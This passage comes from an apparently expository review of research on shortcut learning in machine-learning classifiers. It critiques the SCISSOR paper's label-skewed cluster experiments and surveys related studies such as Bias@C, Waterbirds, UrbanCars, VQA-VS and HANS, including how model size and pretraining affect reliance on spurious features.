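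Some of the skewed clusters may have formed around the core feature, which would leave the harder examples in the balanced clusters. For example, if an image model places most pictures of the letter A close together, Yang and colleagues would count that cluster as skewed. The balanced clusters would contain the letters that the model confuses with each other, so accuracy there would be lower even without a shortcut.

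Chest-XRay may have the same problem. Severe pneumonia might look distinctive enough to form its own clusters, leaving mild cases mixed with healthy lungs in the balanced clusters. Clusters based on the X-ray machine or the patient's size would fit the shortcut explanation better, but the paper reports nothing that would distinguish between these possibilities.

The confound is most serious for GYAFC, where BERT had its 20-point drop. Each pair in GYAFC consists of a formal and an informal version of a sentence, with practically the same topic. If BERT's embeddings grouped sentences purely by topic, both versions would land in the same cluster, and every cluster would be about half formal and half informal. Clusters can be skewed only if many pairs are split between them, probably by something related to style, such as slang, punctuation or sentence length. These are part of formality or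 closely related to it, so a classifier that uses such a cluster may be using the core feature.

The skew could also be due to chance if the clusters are small. Suppose formal and informal sentences are equally common and fall into clusters at random. In a cluster of five, at least four sentences will have the same label 37.5% of the time. In a cluster of 100, the chance that at least 80 will have the same label is about one in a billion. Yang and colleagues don't report the sizes of their clusters.

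Chance imbalances in the clusters' labels could produce much the same pattern as the researchers found. They seem to have sorted the clusters before choosing the test examples, so the test examples' labels helped determine which clusters counted as skewed. A test sentence from a skewed cluster would then usually have the same label as its neighbours in the training set, purely because of the selection. A classifier flexible enough to remember those neighbours would do well on that sentence but score lower on new clusters, where it would have no such neighbours. In a balanced cluster, the neighbours would have mixed labels and be little help, so training on balanced clusters would produce little or no gap between familiar and new clusters.

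### The control doesn't settle the size of the effect

The classifiers trained on balanced clusters are a control for difficulty. They had no consistent gap, which is some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

But the control doesn't show that the two kinds of cluster are equally hard, because classifiers usually do better on the sort of data they trained on. A classifier trained on many book reviews, for example, has learned the words people use about books. After training on skewed clusters, the ID test examples are both more familiar and easier. After training on balanced clusters, the ID examples are more familiar but the OOD examples are easier, so the two effects can cancel out.

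A simple model shows how much this matters. Let m be the number of points a classifier gains from familiar clusters, h the number it loses because balanced clusters are harder, and s the number due to the shortcut. If the effects add up, the gaps between ID and OOD accuracy are:

Gap after skewed training = m + h + s

Gap after balanced training = m − h

For BERT on GYAFC, the gaps are about 20 and 3 points, assuming the 3-point gap also favours the ID test, which the paper doesn't state. These gaps give two equations with three unknowns, so many combinations of values fit.

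| Familiarity (m) | Difficulty (h) | Shortcut (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 17 |
| 5 | 2 | 13 |
| 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 11.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

The values in the last row would produce both gaps without any shortcut. Familiarity effects as large as the one in that row may occur between separate datasets. In *RAZOR*, BERT trained on SNLI scored 21.5 points lower on MNLI than on SNLI, while BERT trained on MNLI scored only 3.65 points lower on SNLI than on MNLI. Assuming no shortcuts, the same equations give m = 12.6 and h = 8.9.

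The paper suggests that the asymmetry arises because SNLI contains more shortcuts than MNLI. This is plausible because a model can often predict SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone. But MNLI also covers several genres of text, so training on it may simply prepare a model better for other data. Similarly, the balanced clusters in Yang and colleagues' experiment could be more varied than the skewed ones.

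Familiarity should matter less between two parts of one dataset than between two datasets, so 11.5 is probably too high for GYAFC. Something about the skewed clusters other than difficulty and familiarity therefore likely contributes to the gap. However, its contribution could be much smaller than 20 points, and in GYAFC it may have little to do with topics.

### Changing only the skew

A better experiment would use the same clusters throughout and change only the proportions of the labels within them. The researchers would cluster the embeddings of a frozen pretrained model, then keep only the clusters that have plenty of examples of each label. They would read samples from each cluster to confirm that its examples share a topic.

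They could then draw several training sets from those clusters. With food and furniture reviews, the sets might look like this:

| Majority share | Food, positive | Food, negative | Furniture, positive | Furniture, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 90%, reversed | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

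Every training set has 200 reviews, 100 of each label and 100 on each topic. Every classifier would be tested on the same new food and furniture reviews, with balanced labels. Any unusually hard or easy test examples would then affect all the classifiers, and none would have the advantage of having trained on more reviews about one of the topics.

If skewed clusters lower accuracy, scores on this test should fall as the majority share rises. A classifier trained on the 90% set should also mislabel negative food reviews, while one trained on the reversed set should mislabel positive ones. The difficulty of the reviews alone couldn't explain this reversal, because both classifiers would label the same reviews.

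Testing at several levels of skew is necessary because results at a single level can be misleading. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added increasing amounts of noise to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained small networks on clean and slightly noisy pictures, then picked the networks that did best at the fourth of ten noise levels. Those trained by ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) averaged 77.8% accuracy at that level, but only 47.7% at the next and 26.5% at the one after, so a test at the fourth level alone would have made them look fairly robust.

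When Li and colleagues rotated the digits, networks trained on upright and strongly rotated pictures sometimes did worse on slightly rotated ones than networks trained on upright pictures alone. Success at an extreme level of skew therefore might not carry over to milder levels. For the two-layer transformers that Chou and Hoang trained on odd and even sums, accuracy even rose with skew.

A further control would test whether it matters that reviews in the same cluster have similar embeddings. Researchers could assign the reviews to arbitrary groups with the same sizes and label skew as the real clusters. If training on these groups lowered accuracy just as much, the clusters in the embedding space would not be the cause.

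Each training run would need to be repeated with several random seeds, and the test sets would need to be larger. With 5,000 examples in each test set, the standard error of the gap between two accuracies near 80% would fall from 2.5 points to 0.8, small enough to detect a 3-point difference.

The last step would be to test the same classifiers on reviews from another website, to see whether the effect matters outside the original dataset. The researchers would have to check the skew there too, because the shortcut would raise accuracy if that site's customers also liked the food and disliked the furniture. To account for this, they could assign each new review to the nearest original cluster and report the accuracy for each combination of cluster and label.

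### Related work since 2025

Yang and colleagues presented their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published replication or detailed critique of the comparison.

The experiments of Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, are similar in one respect, because they deliberately change how often a concept occurs with a label. They call this frequency coverage and define it as:

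C(y, k) = (number of examples with label y that show concept k) / (number of examples with label y)

In the original 200 reviews, the coverage of "food" is 0.9 among positive reviews and 0.1 among negative ones. Low coverage was common in image datasets. It was below 0.05 for 26.9% of the pairs of labels and concepts in CelebA, 33.9% in Derm7pt, a collection of skin images, and 67.2% in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. CUB's share is high partly because many species never have certain markings. Resampling the images to make every label equally common left the ranking of the pairs largely unchanged.

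Ahammed and colleagues then reduced the coverage of particular pairs and found that the model represented those pairs less well. One of their measures was how well a linear classifier could recognise the concept in images with a given label. In the shop example, this would be like a model trained on few negative food reviews being worse at recognising that a negative review is about food. That could be one step towards a shortcut, but it is different from calling the review positive.

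## What happens when the groups are known in advance?

The *SCISSOR* comparison is hard to interpret largely because nobody knows what its clusters contain. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the group themselves, such as reviews that mention food or birds pictured over water. They can then check whether being in the group should affect the label, and vary how often the group appears with each label.

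A named group isn't necessarily a cluster. Experiments on named groups can show that label skew within a meaningful group causes errors, but not that the errors happen because the group's embeddings are close together.

### Measuring reliance on a concept

Zhou and colleagues studied reviews of shoes on Amazon, films on IMDB, businesses on Yelp, and restaurants in a dataset called CeBaB. They also used BoolQ, where each example is a passage with a yes-or-no question about it. People had already labelled the concepts in CeBaB. For the other datasets, the researchers asked ChatGPT which concepts the texts mentioned, took the most common ones, and kept those they thought should not affect the label. ChatGPT then labelled the texts for each concept twice, and the researchers kept only the concept labels that matched.

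In a check of these labels on one concept, service in CeBaB, ChatGPT matched the human labels 90.4% of the time. The average agreement for the five annotators was 92.9%. Other concepts may be harder to separate from opinions. In the shoe reviews, for example, the words most strongly associated with style included the compliment "stylish" and the complaint "frumpy".

Their measure of how far a classifier relies on a concept, Bias@C, compares four accuracies. A hypothetical sentiment classifier might have these:

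| | Mentions food | Doesn't mention food | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96% | 90% | Δ₁ = 6 |
| Negative reviews | 80% | 90% | Δ₀ = −10 |

The score is the difference between the two differences:

Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀

Here the score is 6 − (−10) = 16 points, so the classifier leans towards "positive" when a review mentions food. A negative score would mean that it leans towards "negative". The lean is fairly mild, because the highest possible score is 200, which a classifier gets if it calls every food review positive and every furniture review negative (Δ₁ = 100 and Δ₀ = −100).

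The shoe and CeBaB reviews have five ratings instead of two labels, so Zhou and colleagues average the difference over all ten pairs of ratings. The middle rating cancels out of this average, and the highest and lowest ratings count twice as much as the ones next to them.

Bias@C can be above zero even when a model uses no shortcut. If customers complain about food more subtly than about other things, a classifier that judges only the opinion will still miss more of the negative food reviews. A score that changes when the training data changes is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the score itself.

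### Deleting the exceptions

To increase the skew, Zhou and colleagues took one concept at a time and deleted every training text that mentioned it and had the less common kind of label. In the new training set for colour, for example, all the reviews that mentioned colour were positive, with no exceptions, as in the ice cream example. The reviews that didn't mention colour stayed the same. Among shoe reviews that mentioned size and Yelp reviews that mentioned service, negative ones were more common, so the researchers kept those.

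They fine-tuned one DistilBERT model on the original data and another on the skewed data, then tested both on the same texts. The table shows accuracy on test texts that mention the concept, with balanced labels.

| Concept | Bias@C, original | Bias@C, skewed | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: colour | 1.38 | 14.99 | 55.50% | 48.19% |
| Shoes: size | 2.11 | −3.77 | 55.94% | 47.76% |
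| Films: music | 12.07 | 8.25 | 88.93% | 89.30% |
| Yelp: food | 3.42 | 3.93 | 97.09% | 97.58% |
| Yelp: service | 2.44 | −3.85 | 97.23% | 95.14% |
| CeBaB: food | −0.71 | 14.94 | 74.12% | 58.14% |
| BoolQ: history | 5.21 | 50.63 | 57.85% | 55.22% |

Across the four review datasets, Bias@C moved in the direction of the skew for 11 of 12 concepts. Average accuracy on texts that mentioned the concept fell from 79.38% to 74.31%.

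Deleting texts also shrinks the training set and changes its overall mix of labels, and either change could lower accuracy by itself. Average accuracy fell by 5.07 points on texts that mention the concept and by 1.52 points on texts that don't, which serve as a control. The difference of 3.55 points is only a rough estimate of the harm from the skew, because the deletions also left the classifier with fewer training examples that mention the concept.

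The control matters most for CeBaB, which had only 7,350 training texts to begin with. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they skewed food in CeBaB, the model's accuracy fell by 10.48 points on texts about food and by 12.05 points on the rest. A shortcut based on food can't easily explain the larger drop on the other texts, so the smaller training set or the new mix of labels probably caused much of the loss.

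LLaMA 2's Bias@C also changed less, moving an average of 1.8 points towards the skew over the 12 review concepts, compared with 6.3 for DistilBERT.

The largest change was for history in BoolQ, where DistilBERT's Bias@C rose by 45 points. This fits the log-odds argument, because DistilBERT was only about 60% accurate on a task where guessing would give 50%. Evidence that is right 60% of the time adds only ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 to the log-odds, so even a modest correlation can outweigh it. For LLaMA 2, which was about 80% accurate, Bias@C rose only from 0.82 to 2.73. However, BoolQ was also the smallest dataset, with 2,393 training examples before any deletions.

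### Why did the bias for music fall?

Music in film reviews is the exception. Bias@C fell from 12.07 to 8.25 even though the skew had increased. Most reviews that mentioned music were already positive, so deleting the negative ones may not have changed the training set much.

The rest could be chance, because Bias@C combines the sampling errors of four accuracies. If each accuracy were 90% on 200 test texts, its standard error would be 2.1 points, and the standard error of Bias@C would be 4.2 points. Zhou and colleagues report one score for each fine-tuned classifier and no error bars, so a drop of 3.8 points isn't strong evidence against a shortcut.

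For eight concepts, they also made a third training set by deleting texts with the more common label until the labels were balanced among texts that mentioned the concept. With the other two sets, this gives three levels of skew. The table shows DistilBERT's Bias@C at each level.

| Concept | More common label | Balanced | Original | Fully skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | Negative | 2.25 | 2.11 | −3.77 |
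| Shoes: colour | Positive | 2.54 | 1.38 | 14.99 |
| Shoes: style | Positive | 9.79 | 11.56 | 13.74 |
| Films: acting | Positive | 2.04 | 3.70 | 8.69 |
| Films: comedy | Positive | −0.37 | 2.51 | 5.14 |
| Films: music | Positive | 7.71 | 12.07 | 8.25 |
| Yelp: food | Positive | −0.88 | 3.42 | 3.93 |
| Yelp: service | Negative | 1.57 | 2.44 | −3.85 |

When the data went from balanced to fully skewed, the score moved in the direction of the skew for all eight concepts, though by only half a point for music. This is some of the paper's best evidence that the skew itself matters, since chance would rarely produce eight changes in the expected direction.

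The balanced column also shows that not all of the bias comes from the training labels, since style still scores 9.79 when its labels are balanced. Among reviews that mention style, positive ones may be easier to classify because a word like "stylish" reveals the sentiment. The model may also have learned the association during pretraining. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

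Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the classifier relied on a few words instead of the whole concept. During training, they hid the ten words most strongly associated with each concept. Bias@C fell for most concepts but stayed above zero, and for colour it rose from 1.38 to 5.94. They concluded that the shortcut doesn't depend on just a few words. But people can refer to food with thousands of words, so a classifier that had separately learned "pizza", "burger" and hundreds of others would give much the same result. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the shortcut is based on meaning or on a long list of words.

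### Skewed examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight labelled examples followed by a text to classify. In the skewed prompts, the four examples with the concept had one kind of label and the four without it had the other. In the balanced prompts, both kinds of label were equally common with and without the concept. They averaged the results over three different sets of examples.

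This is a cleaner comparison than the fine-tuning experiment because the number of examples and the label totals stay the same. The effect was much smaller. Average accuracy on texts with the concept fell from 76.80% with balanced prompts to 76.42% with skewed ones, and on texts without it from 76.37% to 75.58%. Bias@C never changed by more than 3.6 points in the review datasets.

The direction of these changes is uncertain because the paper contradicts itself about two concepts. The text describes the skewed examples for Yelp service as negative, while the results table marks them as positive, and the reverse is true of service in CeBaB. Bias@C moved towards the skew for nine of the 12 concepts if the table is correct, but for seven if the text is correct, which is close to what chance would produce.

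GPT-3.5 scored 11.58 for style even with balanced prompts, which is similar to the fine-tuned DistilBERT's score. Because the two models learned the task in different ways, their similar scores support the idea that positive reviews about style are easier to classify, or that negative ones are harder.

### Writing the missing reviews

Balancing a concept by deleting texts wastes data, so Zhou and colleagues also tried adding them. If a dataset had too few negative reviews that mentioned food, they took negative reviews about other things and asked ChatGPT to add a mention of food without changing the sentiment. For example, ChatGPT added to a complaint about a zoo that the only food came from a small café with limited choices.

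For the eight concepts in the table above, the average size of Bias@C fell from 4.90 with the original data to about 3.4 with deletion and to 2.74 with the added texts. Average accuracy on texts with the concept rose from 79.24% with the original data to 80.38% with the added texts.

These results probably overstate the benefit. Zhou and colleagues chose the eight concepts because their Bias@C was above 1 in the original data. Some of those scores would have been high partly by chance and would tend to fall in a second training run even with the same data. The added texts also didn't always lower the score. For LLaMA 2, the score for music rose from 5.35 to 8.01.

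### Guessing where a writer comes from

A program that identifies a writer's native language from English text is taking a shortcut if it relies on topic, because researchers want it to use signs such as misplaced prepositions. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 260,000 posts from Reddit forums about Europe, written by people with ten different native languages. It identified the native language correctly for 52.5% of writers on new posts from those forums, but for only 25.7% on posts from unrelated forums. Guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

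The words that best distinguished the languages were mostly about places. For Finnish, they included "Helsinki", "sauna" and "Nokia". When Kumar and colleagues hid the 20 most distinctive words for each language in the test posts, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on the European forums and by 4.7 points on the others. The classifier and the rest of each post stayed the same, so these words influenced its predictions.

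This doesn't show how much of the original 26.8-point gap between forums was due to topic, because posts on unrelated forums may also be harder to classify for other reasons. A simpler classifier that used only features of style, such as sentence length and function words like "the" and "of", lost 2.7 points between the two kinds of forum. That suggests style transfers well, but this classifier's accuracy was only 21.2% on the European forums, so it couldn't have fallen by much.

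Kumar and colleagues then trained the classifier to discard information about topic. On student essays, this raised accuracy on unfamiliar subjects from 58.3% to 60.4% and hardly affected accuracy on familiar ones. But on the unrelated Reddit forums, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 22.9%. Topic may have been a useful clue there too, because Finns might mention Finland on any forum. The method may also have removed some information about style.

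Their network wasn't pretrained, so the experiment isn't evidence about clusters in a pretrained model. In *MASKER*, Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem in fine-tuned models such as BERT, which tended to rely on a few keywords. A BERT classifier trained on food reviews was 19.2 points less accurate on film reviews. Training it to rely less on keywords reduced the gap to 10.9 points. Moon and colleagues didn't vary how often the keywords occurred with each label, so this is evidence that the model relied on keywords, but not that skewed labels were the reason.

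### Birds, hair and negation

Image researchers can control a spurious feature more tightly because they can paste one picture onto another, as Sagawa and colleagues did for Waterbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type of bird got the matching background, so there were 56 waterbirds on land, about 1,060 waterbirds on water, about 180 landbirds on water and about 3,500 landbirds on land.

In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the accuracy on each of the four groups by that group's share of the training set, so the 97.3% average quoted earlier is for data with the same skew as the training set.

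They also tested ordinary training on two datasets whose groups occur naturally. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender. In MNLI, the spurious feature is whether the second sentence contains a word such as "never" or "nobody".

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
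| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (implied sentences with a negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

All three models got at least 99.9% of the training examples right in every group. They had learned the exceptions in the training data but not a rule that worked on new exceptions, as Puli and colleagues' account of memorisation would predict.

After one pass through the Waterbirds data, the network had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. A rule based only on the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The network apparently learned something close to this rule first and memorised most of the exceptions later. Training that minimises the loss of the worst group raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, also after one pass, so the network was able to learn more about the birds.

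Waterbirds gives a fairly direct test of whether the background affects predictions, because the researchers chose each background independently of the bird's appearance. They used only one level of skew, but Kirichenko and colleagues varied it and found that worst-group accuracy was much lower when the skew was strong. Together, the results support a causal claim about skewed labels, although the groups were defined by background rather than by cluster.

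CelebA and MNLI give weaker support because their groups, based on gender and negation respectively, were not randomized. Blond men, for example, may be harder to classify for some other reason, such as shorter hair.

### Groups hidden inside a diagnosis

In medicine, a label can cover several kinds of patient that nobody has recorded separately. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020) showed that good overall results can conceal poor results in one of these groups. One of its examples is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A classifier detected the condition much better in patients who already had a drain than in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

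The drain is a good candidate for a shortcut, but the difference between the two groups doesn't prove that the classifier used it. Patients with a drain may also have larger and more visible collapses. A stronger test would be to compare the classifier's results on X-rays that differ only in whether a drain is visible, or to train classifiers on data that vary in how common drains are among the sick patients.

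The source of an X-ray can cause similar trouble because a network can recognise it almost perfectly, as *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* found in 2025. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which models for diagnosing COVID became much worse when researchers removed cues such as hospital tags from the images. Removing a tag leaves the lungs unchanged, so this is better evidence that the models relied on those cues than a comparison between two groups of patients would be.

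### When a dataset has two shortcuts

Most of these experiments examine one spurious feature at a time, but a real review has a topic, a length, a style and an author. Li and colleagues built the image dataset UrbanCars to study two at once. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car has a city or country background and a city or country object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%.

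A network trained in the ordinary way scored 97.6% on data with the same skew. The table shows its approximate accuracy in each kind of group.

| Background | Object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't match the car | Matches | 82.3% |
| Matches the car | Doesn't match | 86.4% |
| Doesn't match the car | Doesn't match | 28.4% |

The log-odds argument explains why accuracy collapses only in the last row. Each shortcut is right 95% of the time, so it contributes ln 19 = 2.94 to the log-odds. When only one shortcut is wrong, the other cancels it and the prediction depends on the car itself. When both are wrong, the evidence from the car has to outweigh 5.89, which requires a cue that is right more than 99.7% of the time. Two moderately reliable shortcuts can therefore reduce accuracy far more together than the results for each one suggest.

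Li and colleagues then tried to remove one shortcut at a time. One method discarded training images until the labels were balanced for each background. A mismatched background alone no longer reduced the network's accuracy, but the drop from a mismatched object alone grew from 11.3 to 36.4 points. When they balanced the labels for each object instead, the drop from a mismatched background grew from 15.4 to 60.2 points. They compare this to Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

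The best rule for the data would also show part of this effect. Once the background carries no information, the object is the only shortcut left, and the background can no longer offset it when it is wrong. Discarding images also leaves fewer cars to learn from, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a method that kept all the images but gave more weight to the groups with the highest loss also strengthened the remaining shortcut. With labels for the background alone, this method increased the drop in accuracy from a mismatched object to 26.9 points.

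The same thing could happen to a developer who balances a review dataset by topic. If food reviews also tend to be short and positive, a classifier that can no longer use the topic might rely more on length.

### A watermark that means "carton"

Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many of the training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, apparently because they came from the websites of carton factories. None of the carton images in the validation set have one. ResNet-50, a standard image network, got 48% of those right, compared with 76% for ImageNet as a whole.

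Adding a similar watermark to every validation image raised ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 40 points but lowered its accuracy across all classes from 76.1% to 49.4%. Averaged over a range of models, accuracy rose by 26.7 points on cartons and fell by 10.7 points overall.

The rise for cartons is strong evidence of a shortcut, because covering part of a picture shouldn't normally make it easier to recognise. The overall fall is weaker evidence, because the watermark may simply have hidden what was in the images. The probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.56 percentage points on average, so the model probably assigned most of the newly misclassified images to other classes.

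This experiment compares each image with and without the watermark, so it is a good test of how the watermark affects a trained model. It doesn't vary the training data, so the claim that the skewed carton images created the shortcut is an inference. The inference is plausible because there is no other obvious reason for a network to associate Chinese characters with cardboard boxes.

Li and colleagues report that Whac-A-Mole effects occur in ImageNet as well, but this evidence is much less convincing than the evidence from UrbanCars because the numbers are small. For example, a method meant to reduce reliance on texture increased the rise in carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. That is a difference of three images, since the validation set has only 50 per class.

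### Questions about pictures

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture. Many questions, such as what colour a banana is, have an obvious answer that doesn't require the picture. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduces VQA-VS, a benchmark that tests nine kinds of shortcut. Some depend on the question, such as its type ("what colour") or a keyword ("banana"), some on the objects in the picture, and some on combinations of these.

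For each kind of shortcut, they divided the questions into groups, such as all questions with the keyword "banana". They measured how evenly the answers in a group were spread with the normalised entropy:

ê = −Σ pₘ ln pₘ / ln M

Here pₘ is the share of answer m and M is the number of different answers. The value is 1 if all answers are equally common and approaches 0 as the share of one answer approaches 100%. Si and colleagues counted a group as imbalanced if its value was below 0.9. The food cluster in the 200 reviews has 90 positive and 10 negative reviews, so its value would be 0.47.

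They put the questions with rare answers from each imbalanced group into an out-of-distribution test set. An answer was rare if it occurred less than 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. In the review example, the average is 50 and the limit is 60, so the test set would consist of the ten negative food reviews and the ten positive furniture reviews, all of which the cluster rule would get wrong.

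All the models did worse on these tests than on ordinary ones. LXMERT, a pretrained model for pictures and text, scored 72.2% on the ordinary test and 53.7% on average across the nine special ones. Accuracy was lower for the kinds of shortcut whose groups were more imbalanced in the training data.

That last result is only a correlation among nine test sets, which also differ in other ways. Sorting the training questions by type gives 65 large groups, while sorting by type, keyword and object together gives 183,683 mostly tiny ones. The test sets also contain different questions, some of which may be harder.

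Si and colleagues trained UpDn, a non-pretrained model, on training sets of a fixed size while varying the share of questions with common answers. As that share grew, accuracy on questions with rare answers fell substantially for all nine kinds of shortcut. Accuracy on questions with common answers rose quickly and levelled off once those questions made up about 30% of the training data.

The fixed size rules out one of the main objections to the fine-tuning experiment by Zhou and colleagues, so the result is stronger evidence of causation than the correlation. But it still mixes the effect of skew within groups with the effect of how often each answer appears overall. Some answers, such as "purple", may be rare in every group. Replacing questions that have these answers with questions that have more common ones gives the model less practice on the rare answers, whatever the keyword is. To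 isolate the skew within groups, an experiment would also have to keep the total number of each answer fixed.

VQA-VS also exposed a problem with an earlier benchmark, VQA-CP v2, which nearly reverses the answer distributions between training and testing. Some methods did well on VQA-CP v2 by avoiding whatever answer had been common in training. In the review example, a classifier that learned "food means negative" would score 90% on the reversed test without using the customers' opinions. The LMH method raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 41.6% to 52.0% but lowered its average on the nine VQA-VS tests from 46.8% to 45.9%.

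## Are larger and newer models less affected?

Much of the evidence so far comes from models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. Yang and colleagues conclude in *SCISSOR* that larger models are naturally more resistant to semantic shortcuts. If they are right, the problem should shrink as developers replace BERT with larger models.

Their main evidence is that LLaMA did almost equally well on skewed and balanced clusters, while BERT lost about 20 points on GYAFC. The model they cite, Llama 3.2-1B, has about one billion parameters, roughly ten times as many as the base version of BERT but a small fraction of the 70 billion in some other Llama models. LLaMA also came out six years after BERT, has a different architecture and was trained on far more text, so its small gap can't be attributed to size alone. Each model also seems to have had its own clusters, so the two were probably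 not evaluated on the same test.

Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models resist shortcuts because their embeddings are less tightly clustered, but the paper's own figures don't support this explanation. By the Hopkins statistic, which the paper uses to measure clustering, LLaMA has the most clustered embeddings of GYAFC among the three language models. Among the image models, Swin has the most clustered embeddings on both datasets, yet it was also the most accurate on balanced clusters both times. The statistic is unreliable in so many dimensions, so these figures don't show that clustering is harmless.

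A fairer test would compare several sizes of one model family. Researchers would find the clusters once, with a single model, and use the same training and test examples for every size. Several studies have compared sizes within a family, but for other shortcuts.

### Fine-tuned models

Label-skewed clusters can arise in the data a developer uses to fine-tune a classifier, as in the 200 reviews. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where high word overlap between premise and hypothesis is misleading and guessing gets 50%.

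| Model | Pretraining text | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base and scored 9 points higher on HANS. Pretraining a base-size model on ten times as much text raised the score by almost 12 points. Size and pretraining text both helped, and a comparison like the one between BERT and LLaMA, which differ in both, can't separate their effects.

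Neither helped much on a second test, PAWS, which pairs questions that use the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%, and the model without pretraining scored 40.6%.

Tu and colleagues traced the improvement on HANS to a few exceptions in the training data. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs. In 727 of them, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis. The researchers removed pairs in which the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis, starting with those with the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others,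 but it also got much worse.

This suggests that a better pretrained model needs fewer exceptions, but still needs some. In the example with 200 reviews, it might learn a lot from the ten negative food reviews, but in the ice cream example it would have no exceptions to learn from.

Some exceptions are also harder to learn from than others. Quora Question Pairs, the training data for the PAWS test, has 247 exceptions of the right kind, but they barely helped. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on almost 12,000 PAWS examples, accuracy rose slowly and the models had difficulty reaching 90%, while models trained on as many HANS examples quickly reached 100%. A complaint about soup shares much of its vocabulary with a complaint about a sofa, so it may be one of the easier kinds of exception to learn from, but nobody has measured this for clusters.

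Training length also mattered. BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes through the data but kept improving on HANS until about the tenth. In an earlier study with the usual short training, it had scored only 53.8% on HANS. The continued improvement on HANS is evidence against the claim in *SCISSOR* that errors on minority examples must grow as training continues. It also means two models can differ in robustness only because one trained for longer.

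The results seem to conflict with those of Sagawa and colleagues, whose larger image models could do worse on minority groups. One possible reason is that extra parameters help a model memorise exceptions but, in a pretrained model, may also bring better features for the intended task. Which effect is larger could depend on the task and the pretraining. Better pretraining had not solved the problem by 2022, when Du and colleagues wrote in a review that shortcuts still significantly affected how well language models generalised.

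More recent models show no clear benefit from size either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on data with a spurious correlation at a ratio of either 10% or 90%. The table gives accuracy on one instruction-following task after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

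| Model | Ratio 10% | Ratio 90% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 37.4% | 35.8% | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 40.4% | 37.2% | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 42.4% | 38.2% | −4.2 |

The largest model was the most accurate at both ratios, but its accuracy also fell the most when the correlation was stronger. These differences are small and could be noise. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning at the 90% ratio, the order reversed, and the 70B model was the least accurate at 31.4%. With a third method, the 3B model was the most accurate at 45.0%.

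### Sentence structure as a shortcut

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (*Learning the Wrong Lessons*, 2025) examined whether language models associate a subject area with a sentence structure. They defined structure by a template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb and noun. They built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia, giving each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own template. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes to complete the facts, then tested them with either the template they had seen with that kind of fact or a template from another subject area.

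The table gives the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models. The last two columns give results for templates that the researchers rewrote with the same meaning but a different structure.

| Model | Usual template | Other area's template | Usual template, reworded | Other area's template, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93% | 42% | 53% | 44% |
| 7B | 92% | 51% | 75% | 63% |
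| 13B | 94% | 40% | 84% | 50% |

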